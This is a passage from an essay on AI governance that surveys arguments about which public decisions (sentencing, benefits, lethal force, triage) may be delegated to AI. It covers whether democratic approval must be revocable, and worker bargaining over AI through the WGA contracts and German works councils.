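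Courts may also come to value mercy less. Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, predict that AI adjudication will encourage a shift from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, towards "codified justice". This is Robbins's worry about changing values, applied to courts.

Many human decisions also lack role-reversibility. An immigration officer who refuses a visa will never need one to enter her own country. Either her job is already undemocratic, or role-reversibility is one of several goods and a system can sometimes do without it. The argument is therefore a better case for keeping human juries than for keeping human officials in every government office.

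### Choices without a right answer

Innerarity (2023) argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* that AI cannot take over politics because it is unable to do the work, not because a takeover would be wrong. He says algorithms solve problems that someone has already defined, using categories a computer can calculate with. Politics deals with contested goals, and often with disputes about what the problem is. It begins when people have gathered the data and heard the experts and still don't know what to do. He concedes that a country could hand such decisions to an AI anyway, but says the decisions would be worse.

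This argument is outdated. Innerarity describes AI as working through "if… then" decision trees and binary categories, and his example of human superiority is a child who recognises a cat after seeing two pictures. People now give AI systems vague instructions in ordinary language, and the systems use context to interpret them. His reasons apply to a kind of system that is no longer the most capable, yet he insists that the limit holds at any stage of AI's development. An AI that reasoned about values as well as people do would therefore prove him wrong.

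His second argument, however, would still apply if AI improved. He writes that a democracy's ultimate legitimacy comes from "the popular authorization that underpins those decisions", even if democracies also tend to decide well. But the public could authorize an AI to make some political decisions, so requiring popular authorization doesn't permanently rule out delegating them.

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, offers a stronger reason to keep certain choices human. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, he describes someone choosing between secure work as an accountant and more satisfying work as a musician. Suppose neither job is better overall. They can't be exactly equal either, because then an extra $500 a year for the accountant would make accounting the better choice, and it need not. Chang calls such options "on a par". No further analysis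 will reveal the right one, so the person has to commit to a way of living. An algorithm could name a job, but someone who followed its answer would give up the chance to decide what kind of person to be.

Kozlovski thinks societies face such choices too, for instance when they decide whether scarce health care should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. The agency's choice of *w* may be another such choice. If the options are on a par, even a perfect reasoner cannot find the best one. Some philosophers deny that options are ever on a par. They think that people don't know which option is better, or that "better" is vague. If ignorance were the whole problem, a better reasoner could help.

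Even if Kozlovski is right, his argument rules out delegating only a few tasks to AI. Under it, AI may still advise on hard choices, and once people have settled the priorities, it may apply them to individual cases. He also rejects the common idea that high stakes determine which decisions humans must keep, because people already let AI drive cars and trade stocks.

### Two lists of closed decisions

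Engin and Gordon's July 2026 paper contains one of the most developed lists of such decisions, the "Non-Delegable Core". It covers government decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. For each of these, a human must be present "in the act of deciding". Supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

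Engin and colleagues base their list on accountability, not on how well AI performs. They leave open whether human judgment is better, and they concede that an algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. Their concern is that although engineers can log and audit an AI system, nobody can hold it accountable as they would an official, by punishing it or removing it from office. Adding a second AI to check the first doesn't help, because there is still no person to hold accountable. Having people write the rules isn't enough either, because no one could write adequate rules for these decisions in advance. They also expect the problem to get worse as systems perform better, because officials will be less able to second-guess them.

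The argument is weakest where it moves from accountability to presence. As the paper notes, a minister traditionally answers to parliament for every decision made under her authority, including thousands she never sees. If she can answer for a civil servant's decision in a case she didn't foresee, it isn't obvious why she can't answer for a machine's. A defender can reply that the civil servant is also accountable and knows it while deciding. The philosopher Miller makes a related argument that if institutional authority cannot apply to robots, they cannot hold institutional roles in any deep sense. That would rule out an AI as a civil servant, but it leaves open whether a minister may use an AI as an instrument and take the blame.

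Engin and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people automated debt notices. The government gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case is good evidence that automation can obscure responsibility, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban on delegation, because people chose the scheme's method of calculating debts, which was itself unlawful.

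The Non-Delegable Core permits AI to advise. Under another of its principles, a government fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve results. The paper also covers harm that appears only in aggregate. Removing a single post from a social network rarely threatens anyone's fundamental rights, but millions of removals can narrow what a society is able to discuss. For these, the paper requires continuous monitoring by an institution with the power to correct the pattern, but not a person in each decision.

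UNESCO's list is shorter, and more governments have endorsed it. Its non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, says that "as a rule" people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. The word "cede" still allows AI systems to give advice, and "as a rule" allows exceptions, which any such list needs. An implanted defibrillator, for example, detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, and the patient could die while waiting for a doctor to approve it. The recommendation bases its rule mainly on ultimate human responsibility, whereas many opponents of autonomous weapons appeal to the dignity of the person killed.

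### A right to a good machine decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq challenged this approach in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and harm to third parties. He concluded that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. In his view, the proper limits on machine decisions come from what predictive tools can technically do. Within those limits, he would give people an enforceable right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". That right could help a claimant with a prejudiced caseworker more than a right to have the caseworker decide.

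A model's scores are calibrated, in the statistical sense, if about 60% of the defendants given a 60% chance of missing their court date do miss it, and likewise for every other score. Calibration is worth demanding, but it leaves important questions open. Suppose a model scores every defendant at either 20% or 60%, and both figures are accurate in each of two neighbourhoods with 100 defendants each.

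| | Scored at 60% | Would appear in court | Would appear, but scored at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood | 50 | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| Second neighbourhood | 10 | 76 | 4 (5%) |

If the court detains everyone with the higher score, a reliable defendant from the first neighbourhood is about six times as likely to go to jail as one from the second, even though the model is perfectly calibrated in both. Huq wanted his right to protect equality and due process as well as accuracy, but somebody still has to decide whether this difference is acceptable and at what score a court may detain someone.

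Calibration also requires an outcome to compare with the score. A court can check whether the people it released came back, but it has no comparable way to check whether someone deserved leniency. Huq's right therefore offers little help with the evaluations that most concern Robbins. Engin and colleagues would reply that good calibration improves what a system does without changing who answers for it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could add that it doesn't change who is exposed to the judgment. These replies work only for someone who already cares about more than getting good decisions. Huq challenges them to say what a person loses when a machine treats her accurately and fairly, and she may lose very little when the decision is about a routine benefit claim.

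### Who draws up the list?

People who think some decisions must never be delegated disagree about which ones. For example, a camera might measure a car's speed and automatically fine the driver. A fine is coercive, so Engin and colleagues' Non-Delegable Core, read literally, requires a human to decide it. Robbins could allow the fine because anyone can check the speed measurement. But if an AI recommends prison sentences to a judge, Robbins objects to the recommendation itself, while the Non-Delegable Core can allow it if the judge really decides. UNESCO's rule on life and death covers neither case. Survey respondents also rule out AI in whole occupations that are on none of these lists.

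More careful definitions would remove only some of the disagreement, because the rest reflects different views about what people owe one another. Engin and colleagues decline to say which rights are fundamental, and they leave the boundaries in areas such as immigration and child protection to later researchers. Researchers can propose boundaries, but a benefits office or a court needs a rule that binds people who disagree with it, and being right about ethics does not give anyone the authority to make one. Drawing up the list of decisions that must not be delegated takes moral judgment and affects fundamental rights, so a human has to do it under the Non-Delegable Core's own standard. The standard does not specify which humans, or what should happen when a country's voters want to delegate a decision on the list.

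## The view that the public must approve delegation and be able to revoke it

According to a third view, the public should choose which decisions humans keep, acting through a body, usually a legislature, that answers to everyone the choice will bind. The public may delegate a great deal of work to AI, perhaps even some that the Non-Delegable Core reserves for humans, but it must approve the delegation and remain able to revoke it.

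The argument has five steps.

1. Anyone who holds power over other people owes them a justification, including a reason why she should hold it and not someone else.
2. Giving AI a class of decisions about people changes whose reasons govern those decisions and who answers for them.
3. So the decision to delegate is itself a use of power over everyone whose cases the system will handle.
4. Those people disagree about how to use that power, and many of them cannot escape it. The fairest way to justify it to them is to give each an equal say, which calls for approval by a body that answers to them all.
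5. The people subject to the system change over the years, and so do their opinions. They must therefore be able to withdraw the approval.

Someone who cares only about results will reject the first step, and someone who sees AI as one more office tool will reject the second.

### The right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, defend the first step with an example. A skilled investor isn't entitled to take over a reckless friend's money just because he would manage it better. Being good at making a decision doesn't give someone the right to make it. They complain that even researchers who study the legitimacy of automated decisions mostly ask whether the systems are accurate, efficient and fair.

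Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that power over others raises objections from freedom, equality and collective self-determination even when the powerful use it well. Power must serve the right ends, be used in the right way, and be held by the right people or institutions. His example is the phone apps that traced contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic. A central database would have helped human contact tracers but reduced people's privacy. Google and Apple, whose software the apps depended on, chose a decentralised design that could not feed into manual tracing. Lazar objects that this choice belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the two companies weighed privacy against health correctly. He also thinks it extremely unlikely that an AI could ever have proper authority to govern, however well aligned, and compares giving power to one with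 installing a "benevolent but capricious human dictator".

Unlike the reckless friend, benefit claimants don't decide their own claims now, so an AI that replaced the caseworker would take no decision away from them. Johannes Himmelreich, who has written against "democratizing AI", makes a related point. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he argues that AI enters systems that were already coercive, so it creates no new need for justification. They reply that AI does create a new need whenever it changes who holds power over a person or what kind of power that is.

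One of their examples is COMPAS, software that scores the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Lazar adds that this influence is unusually concentrated. In the past, an individual could affect bail decisions across several American jurisdictions only through the proper legislative and judicial processes, but Northpointe's chief executive could do it by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

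The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. If 500 caseworkers split its million claims a year evenly, each decides 2,000, using her own sense of how much worse it is to refuse a family in need than to overpay one. A model can apply a single value of *w* to every claim. That may well be fairer, since a claimant's chances no longer depend on which caseworker she gets. But whoever chooses *w* now sets policy for every claimant, and that person may be an engineer at a contractor.

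### Lawmakers who cannot appoint lawmakers

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws, because the people delegated that power to it. They gave it authority "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators" (section 141).

This would stop a parliament from handing lawmaking to an AI by ordinary statute, but parliament could still let an AI process visa forms, because Locke was writing about making laws and expected other officials to apply them. Choosing *w* falls somewhere between making laws and applying them.

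Locke also leaves open whether the people, who alone may choose their lawmakers, could choose an AI. He does limit what they can give away, since nobody has arbitrary power over his own life and so nobody can transfer such power to a ruler. But an AI that governed through settled, published laws might not be arbitrary in his sense. Section 138 gives a better reason to doubt that the people could choose an AI. There Locke worries less about assemblies whose members later return to living as ordinary subjects under the same laws as everyone else, which an AI legislature would never do. His reasoning resembles Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument about judges who could stand trial.

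German constitutional law has a modern rule similar to Locke's. Its essential-matters doctrine requires the legislature to authorize state action in fundamental areas by formal statute, according to *Kriterien der Wesentlichkeitslehre des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2019), a briefing from the research service of the German parliament (Bundestag). Another Bundestag briefing gives the democratic reason that parliament is the only state body voters elect directly.

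In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court applied the doctrine to a new technology. A farm owner had sued to stop a fast-breeder nuclear reactor less than a mile away, and a regional court thought parliament needed to set more concrete criteria for such reactors. The Constitutional Court held that only the legislature could decide whether to allow nuclear energy at all, because the decision had far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. But it upheld the existing law, reasoning that the legislature had made the basic decision and so could use open terms such as "existing scientific knowledge" and let agencies adjust safety measures as the science changed. The court also denied that parliament has total priority over the other branches of government.

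Kalkar concerned a dangerous technology, not handing official decisions to a machine, so it supports the argument about AI only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because the court separated the decision to have nuclear power from the licensing of each reactor, much as the decision to delegate is separate from each result of delegating.

*On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, by the political scientists Erman and Furendal (2023), describes a similar structure for AI. Voters authorize a parliament, which sets society's goals. The parliament gives agencies a mandate to carry them out, and the agencies can pass parts of it on. As long as each step is properly authorized, a person can trace a decision about her back to a vote in which she could take part. An AI could have a mandate, for instance to help decide welfare applications within an existing legal framework, but it could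 not set the goals, however good its choices. The people who live under a community's goals ought to work them out together.

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) thinks a society loses something when it gets good laws without deciding on them, because it has good government but isn't responsible for the shape its life takes. He compares this to an assistant ordering new furniture without being told to. Even if the employer was about to ask for it, she can feel wronged, because the decision was hers to make. Slater mostly assumes, rather than shows, that groups can be autonomous in the way individuals can. A voter on the losing side may not feel like the author of a law under any system, even though she had a say in it.

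### Four tests for which tasks need approval

A legislature could not vote on every use of AI. Lazar thinks proper authority matters most where the stakes are high and someone is governing others. None of these writers offers a checklist, but their arguments suggest four tests.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that consent can justify an automated system only if people understand it and have a reasonable alternative. Often people cannot opt out because there is only one provider, every provider uses such systems, or the one school without an algorithm is too far away. Poorer people tend to have the fewest alternatives.

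Disagreement about what a system should aim for is another reason to hold a vote. Stone and Mittelstadt note that when software predicts who will reoffend, reasonable people disagree about how to weigh jailing someone who would not have reoffended against releasing someone who would. Erman and Furendal's insistence that communities set their own aims supports voting in such cases. *Of the People, by the Algorithm*, The Living Library's summary of research on elected representatives, also supports this, listing explicit democratic authorization of objectives among six conditions that determine whether AI strengthens or weakens representation.

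The Kalkar judgment suggests that a delegation needs more approval the harder it is to reverse. The court found it acceptable that the legislature had not yet examined breeder technology and its consequences, because the reactor was only a prototype and did not commit Germany to using the technology on an industrial scale. Likewise, a trial that keeps the old procedure in place needs less approval than a national rollout after which the staff who could run that procedure leave. This test covers only how easily the delegation can be reversed, not its results, and a wrongly refused visa can ruin someone's life even if the office could switch off the software the next day.

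Approval also matters more when a person who could answer for the decisions is no longer involved. In the IFFS interview *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, Erman says that somebody in the chain must be accountable when an AI gets a decision wrong. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Problem of Democratic Legitimacy*, a summary of a talk, she says that automation moves discretion from officials who deal with the public to people who design the system. She thinks this can be acceptable if the designers work inside an accountable public institution, and discusses KROM, a system that Sweden developed publicly. If discretion goes to a private vendor, agencies, contractors and technical intermediaries share responsibility, and each is harder to hold accountable. Her example of a privatised system is Michigan's MiDAS.

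The table applies the tests to five kinds of work.

| Task class | Can people opt out? | Is the aim contested? | Is the step hard to reverse? | Does an answerable person disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal force | No | Yes: who is a target, and how much risk to bystanders is acceptable | Yes, if rival armies automate too | Yes, if the machine picks the target |
| Triage | Rarely | Yes: save the most lives, or put the sickest first | Only if doctors lose practice | Only if no doctor really decides |
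| Elder care | Some can, especially if they can pay | Yes: safety, company and independence can conflict | Yes, once care workers have left | Sometimes, if a machine replaces the carer |
| Spam filtering | Mostly | Hardly | No | Partly, but mistakes usually cost little |
| Weather forecasting | Not from official warnings | No | No, while forecasters keep other methods | No, the weather service still answers |

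Adding up the answers would be a mistake. People cannot opt out of official storm warnings, but a vote on forecasting software would achieve little, because everyone wants the forecast to be right and can check it the next day. Stone and Mittelstadt first consider consent as a justification, which fails where people cannot opt out. They then consider reasons that every reasonable person accepts, find that these are often insufficient where people disagree about the trade-offs, and turn to democratic authorization. This order suggests that a task class needs a vote when people cannot opt out and the aim is contested. The other two tests help settle how demanding the approval should be, for instance whether a city council's vote is enough or a national statute is needed.

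By that standard, a legislature should decide whether to delegate lethal force and triage to AI. A family can buy its grandfather a companion robot without public approval, but a city that replaces home visits with robots needs it, because it is choosing for people who may have no alternative. Spam filtering usually needs no vote, though it would if one filter decided which political messages reached the whole electorate. Lazar points out that an influence too small to matter to any one person can matter a great deal across a population. Forecasting a flood and ordering people out of their homes are different tasks, so they need separate decisions about delegation.

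Amsterdam's council should have voted on Smart Check, because applicants had no other welfare office to go to and the Participation Council disputed the system's aims and proportionality. The pilot could have had a lighter approval procedure than full adoption, because the city could still return to using its caseworkers, as it later did.

### What counts as approval

Even a free referendum that leads to good policies may not be enough. Slater imagines an AI named Landru, after the computer that rules a society in *Star Trek*. It designs better policies than politicians do and tracks public opinion more closely, so politicians start to copy its proposals. When one of them ignores its advice and things go badly, outraged citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru make all policy from then on.

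Slater understands autonomy as a feature of a life over a long period, so a single choice cannot secure it. He mentions a vote every fifty years as an extreme case and concludes that the public needs more than an occasional say. He also thinks people have to know enough about a policy to be responsible for it. He would let an AI draft laws if the public had a regular say over them and could find out why the AI chose them over the alternatives. Some citizens could follow the explanation and pass it on to the rest.

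He doubts that a "black box" could meet this condition. But hidden reasoning matters less for a law than for a decision about one person, because voters can judge an AI's case for a law on its merits, as they do when a politician proposes a law for undisclosed reasons.

Erman and Furendal are stricter. They reject the objection that people could authorize an AI as they authorize a member of parliament, because it assumes the political agenda is already set, and forming that agenda is part of what citizens are supposed to do together. On their argument, Landru would lack authority even if voters renewed its mandate every year. This standard may be too demanding, since most voters now have little part in writing the programmes they vote on. But they can join a party, start one or stand for office, and none of that would affect policy after Landru's referendum.

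Everyday delegation tends to involve the public much less than a referendum would, and people can mistake its popularity for approval. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish power that is legitimate from power that the public believes is legitimate, and warn that people become reluctant to question an institution once it is part of daily life. Years of use without complaint therefore don't amount to authorization, and neither does telling a council about a pilot in the month it is due to start, as Amsterdam did.

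### Why approval must be revocable

Suppose 60 percent of voters in a referendum approve a legally irreversible transfer of benefit decisions to AI, and the electorate has equal numbers of every age from 18 to 77. Thirty years later, half of voters are people who were too young to vote in the referendum. If supporters and opponents have died at the same rate, only 30 percent of current voters ever approved the arrangement, and the other 70 percent cannot change it. By making the transfer irreversible, the original majority has denied later voters their share of political power.

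Revocability is a separate condition from approval because even a fair, informed and specific vote could not justify a delegation that later voters cannot revoke. Locke argued that a legislature could not give away a power it held on behalf of the people, and the voters of one year are in a similar position towards those of later years.

Legislatures do bind their successors when they borrow money, sign treaties or allow reactors that produce long-lived waste. The Kalkar court permitted the reactor, but said the legislature may have a duty to re-examine its policy if unforeseen developments call that policy into question. The legislature can do that only if it still has the power to decide. Giving up that power differs from other irreversible decisions, which may leave later voters with worse options but still let them choose among those options. Constitutions that put some rights beyond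 amendment are a harder case. The best defence of such clauses is that they protect later citizens' ability to govern themselves, and that defence would not apply to a permanent transfer of decisions to AI.

A legal right to revoke delegation is of little use if the agency has dismissed its caseworkers and the vendor holds the records. To be able to take the work back, the agency might leave 100,000 of its million claims with staff so that they stay in practice. At the earlier error rates of 10% for staff and 6% for the AI, this would cause 4,000 more wrong decisions a year than giving the AI every claim. People who think AI should do whatever it does better can fairly ask what those 4,000 claimants get in return. The public is better protected if the system fails or the vendor raises its prices, but the claimants given wrong decisions may never benefit.

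The agency could reduce this unfairness by having staff and the AI decide the same sample of claims, with only the AI's decisions taking effect. The agency would have to pay salaries for this insurance, but the staff's errors would not affect claimants. Comparing the decisions would also help the agency find out whether the AI was still better, although staff may take less care over decisions that have no effect.

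Delegation to some AI systems might be irreversible. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar asks on what basis AI companies consider themselves democratically authorized to pursue such disruptive technology, and whether democratic societies want to build the most powerful systems. If approval must be revocable, and superintelligence would permanently end human control, as Mowshowitz fears, then no majority could validly approve building it.

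### Agencies, majorities and who decides who decides

Legislatures already give agencies broad powers without voting on each use. If parliament has told an agency to decide benefit claims, much of the time the agency shouldn't need permission to use a better tool. Stone and Mittelstadt compare AI with insurance, where the law determines who may sell policies and forbids discrimination, but legislators don't set premiums. They want legislatures and regulators to set limits for AI in the same way and leave technical questions to experts.

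The comparison works as long as the agency hands over only technical questions. A benefits agency that lets a vendor choose *w* has handed over a policy question, and parliament may not have known there was a choice to make. Proponents of public approval can therefore accept delegation to agencies and still ask for a vote when a new system changes who decides the contested part.

A legislature can also leave too much for others to decide. *AVG*, by the digital-rights group epicenter.works, criticises an Austrian draft law on AI in public administration for letting government regulations define where officials may use AI. Under such a law, the legislature chooses who will decide what to delegate to AI, without deciding that itself. Defenders could reply that regulations are quicker to change than statutes and that a minister answers to parliament for them. These are good reasons to leave the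 details to regulations, but weaker reasons to let regulations define which classes of decisions AI may take over.

Voters may also approve something terrible. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that democratic authorization does not guarantee good outcomes, and Lazar requires the right ends and procedures as well as the right people. Courts can enforce some requirements about ends and procedures. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) struck down provisions of two German states' laws that authorized the police to run stored personal data through automated analysis. DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) reports that the court said the police should use the technology only where there is an "identifiable danger", and that both states had to improve their rules.

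This reply makes the view depend partly on the argument that some decisions can't be delegated, because a court can overrule a majority only by appealing to rights that the majority may not simply vote away. Defenders of public approval also have to accept that voters may wrongly reject a system. If voters reject one that would spare 40,000 people a year a wrong decision, its supporters can campaign for another vote, but officials must not install it anyway.

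Voters don't have equal influence in practice, because money and education affect who gets heard. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a vote in an unequal democracy can still confer some. That is reasonable, but it reassures poor claimants least, because they have the least influence as voters and are the least able to opt out.

The remaining objection is that this view leads to a regress. If the legislature should decide what to delegate, somebody must have decided that it should, and somebody else must have given them the authority to decide that. Part of this problem appears in the scale that *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) uses to describe how far an organisation has shared its power. The scale runs from one authority deciding alone to that authority having handed a whole area to a "constitutional order", which also makes the "metagovernance" decisions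 about when and how to use democratic processes. But in an AI company that starts at the bottom of the scale, the company's leaders would presumably decide whether to move up.

Locke ended the regress of approvals with the people, who set up the legislature. But no people voted on its own membership before it existed, and hardly anyone alive today voted for the older constitutions. This would defeat the view if an approval were valid only if it followed an unbroken series of earlier approvals. Courts and property also rest on arrangements that nobody approved at the start, however, and one reason to accept them is that the people who live under them can change them. If citizens can revise a procedure, including the rules on who may vote, its origins matter less. Revocability therefore helps to justify the approving body as well as the delegation.

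People outside the procedure cannot revise it. Erman and Furendal regard the EU's AI Act as legitimate because its authority comes ultimately from EU citizens, but they also note that the EU hopes its rules will set the standard for the rest of the world, where nobody had a vote on them. The problem is starker with lethal force, because a parliament could approve autonomous weapons after a long and well-informed debate and still not answer to any of the people its army will use them against.

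## The view that those directly concerned should decide

A decision to delegate to AI can change a few people's lives and barely affect everyone else, yet a vote in parliament counts every citizen equally. Some people would therefore leave the choice to those it affects most, such as patients and their families, the professions, workers, and the firms that employ them.

The people directly concerned often know more than voters do. In a warehouse where an algorithm sets the pace, the people lifting the boxes know which jobs take longer than they appear to. Those directly concerned also live with the result, whereas a voter who will never claim a benefit loses little by getting the question wrong. In the British and American surveys on benefit claims, for instance, non-recipients misjudged how far recipients would trust an AI.

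People also want different things. Suppose a counselling service has 1,000 clients, of whom 700 would rather talk to an AI and 300 to a person. A majority vote would give 300 clients a counsellor they don't want, while letting each client choose would give everyone the kind they prefer. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticises "homogenizing democracy", which tries to discover the majority's true values and then organises all of society around them. He points out that Christians are not allowed to force everyone else to go to church.

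The comparison fits the counselling service better than the benefits agency. If each claimant could set *w* for her own claim, most would pick a value so high that the agency refused almost nobody. Taxpayers, who are also concerned, though less directly, would cover the cost.

### Himmelreich and his critics

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five arguments against giving more people a say in more decisions about AI. He opposes broad, direct participation in everything from design to deployment, but he does not object to parliaments regulating AI.

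His first argument, which Stone and Mittelstadt dispute, is that AI creates no new need for democratic approval. He thinks approval is needed when something coerces people, pervades their lives or organises cooperation across society, and that an AI system does these things only as part of a larger institution, such as a tax office. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that search engines and social networks have their pervasive influence only because of their algorithms. This is a good reason to regulate the companies, but it doesn't show that the public should help design their systems. The reply is stronger when applied to governments. Dutch civil servants have introduced algorithms on their own authority, so a system can belong to an answerable institution without citizens having had any say in it.

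Himmelreich also considers wider participation redundant. Democracies already have laws and agencies to settle broad questions, such as how well a system must perform, and he would leave narrower ones, such as which data to train it on, to experts and developers. Wielinga and Buijsman imagine a law that permits generative AI as long as its output carries a watermark. Passing it would not mean that the public had decided to let firms replace their translators. Himmelreich could answer that a legislature that leaves staffing to firms has decided that, as it did when word processors replaced typists. But his broad and narrow questions are hard to separate. What value the benefits agency should give *w*, for example, is both a broad question and a narrow one.

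His argument about the burden of participation is harder to answer. Taking part requires time and money, and the people with the most at stake often have the least of both, so the better-off end up speaking for everyone. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants and involve them more in governing AI systems than in designing them, because design takes more work. They concede that some benefit claimants are too ill to take part and need a representative. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises the same concern about burden and favors indirect democratic oversight, but adds that AI could reduce the time and money people need to deliberate and contest decisions.

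Himmelreich also argues that participation is morally short-sighted and creates oversights. Misjudgments like those in the benefit surveys should worry him. Wielinga and Buijsman partly agree, since they doubt that majority voting alone protects minorities. They argue that an elected government can order a system and still oppress a group whose views it never properly heard. That is a reason to give claimants more say than other voters.

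Finally, he thinks democracy is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it, such as discriminatory hiring software. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a process in which mistreated groups have real influence would probably help. Even if it didn't, they think people are owed a hearing. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Participants did not think the algorithm was fairer after it was explained to them, but they did after they were allowed to discuss and change the division, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. People may value being heard, or, as Wielinga and Buijsman admit, the participants may have discovered that the division was already the best available.

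Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common objections to democratization are misconceptions, but accept that it may have real drawbacks. Himmelreich himself favors more democratic administration. His position only partly supports letting patients or workers decide, because a patients' assembly would also take time and money and have blind spots.

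### Consent, self-rule and bargaining

Those directly concerned can exercise control in three different ways. The first is individual consent, where each person decides about her own case. A patient may refuse to let an AI read her scan, but she has no say in whether the hospital buys the system. Her refusal is also of little use unless a doctor is available to read the scan instead.

Under professional self-rule, the members of a profession set a standard for everyone in it. Doctors might agree not to sign any diagnosis they have not reached themselves. Such a rule covers a whole class of tasks, and the people who set it understand the work. But they also have their own interests, and might resist a tool that threatens their fees, or welcome one that removes tedious work even if it leaves patients worse off. *“Democratizing” artificial intelligence in medicine and healthcare*, a review of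 how people use the term, describes a school of thought that holds that the professionals who develop and use AI need democratic direction as much as the AI does.

When employers and staff bargain over what AI will do, each side gives up some of what it wants. The agreement binds both, so a worker gets protection she could rarely obtain alone. How much she gains depends on what the staff can threaten or what rights the law guarantees them.

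### What Hollywood's writers won

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, went on strike all summer, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a studio cannot require a writer to use AI to write. It must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI, and writers cannot lose credit because of that material. The union could still challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

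So the writers gained more say than most workers have over whether they themselves use AI, but no say over whether studios use it. A studio may still have AI produce a draft and hire a writer to rework it, as long as the studio follows the rules on disclosure, credit and pay.

The next round of bargaining changed little. KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) reported a four-year deal in April after less than a month of negotiations. According to the WGA's summary, the contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds one duty. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the union in writing. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but it cannot veto the licence or dictate its terms. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*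 called the summary "fairly light" on AI and expected the issue to get harder over the next four years.

The union had other priorities. Its health fund was in trouble, and it won a projected $321 million or more in additional contributions. Writers may well have been right to care more about health insurance, but their choice shows that bargaining is a limited way to control delegation. A union has to trade its demands on AI against everything else its members need, and it has no duty to protect whatever interest the public has in films that people wrote.

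The contract is revocable in a sense, because the two sides can renegotiate when it expires in May 2030, but the union's position could be much weaker by then. A strike works because studios need writers. The better AI gets at writing scripts, the less a strike costs the studios, so writers may lose their bargaining power when they most need it.

### German works councils

German workers have rights over new technology that don't depend on a strike. Employees of a private firm can elect a works council, and the firm needs the council's agreement on certain subjects, including the introduction and use of technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a textile employers' association, accepts that this covers any AI system that could monitor staff even in theory. Firms therefore regularly need the council's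 agreement to introduce AI. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

This gives staff a say over whether and how the firm uses such a system, though the board can overrule them. But the right exists to protect employees from surveillance, so it might not cover a system that replaced a firm's translators and recorded nothing about the remaining staff, even though losing their jobs would affect the translators far more than monitoring would. For AI in general, the firm has to inform and consult the council, which may bring in an outside expert. *Germany*, by the employment law firm Littler, explains that a breach of this duty does not entitle the council to have the system removed.

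A dispute in Hamburg tested the limits of the stronger right, co-determination, under which an employer needs the works council's agreement. An employer had allowed staff to use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser, and the works council objected. On 16 January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court held that the council had no right of co-determination, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council into action?* The law firm SKW Schwarz reports that the court saw the employer's guidelines as concerning how people did their work, which is for the employer to direct. The court also found that ChatGPT was not on the company's systems and that any record of its use came from the browser, which an agreement between the two sides already covered.

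The council therefore had no binding say over whether or how staff used ChatGPT. Individual employees could choose, because the employer permitted the tool without requiring it. Littler presents the ruling as a relief to those who had come to value the time it saved. Here individual consent and collective control conflicted. The individual choice may not stay free for long, because once most of a team works faster with AI, a manager may expect the others to keep up.

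Advisers to employers still take works councils seriously. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) tells companies to check early whether they need to involve the council. *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, outlines an agreement that covers both the introduction of AI systems and later changes to them.

Unions want works councils to have more say over AI. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, accepts that the German economy needs AI but insists that works councils share in the decision to introduce it. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from the national union federation DGB, calls for new co-determination rules, while acknowledging that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees and working conditions are rare. New rights would not help staff who have no works council. Benecke (2026), in *Rechtspolitische Vorschläge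 zur Weiterentwicklung des BetrVG*, discusses AI alongside the older problem of obstruction of new councils, which happens mostly at the first election.

### Who is missing from the table

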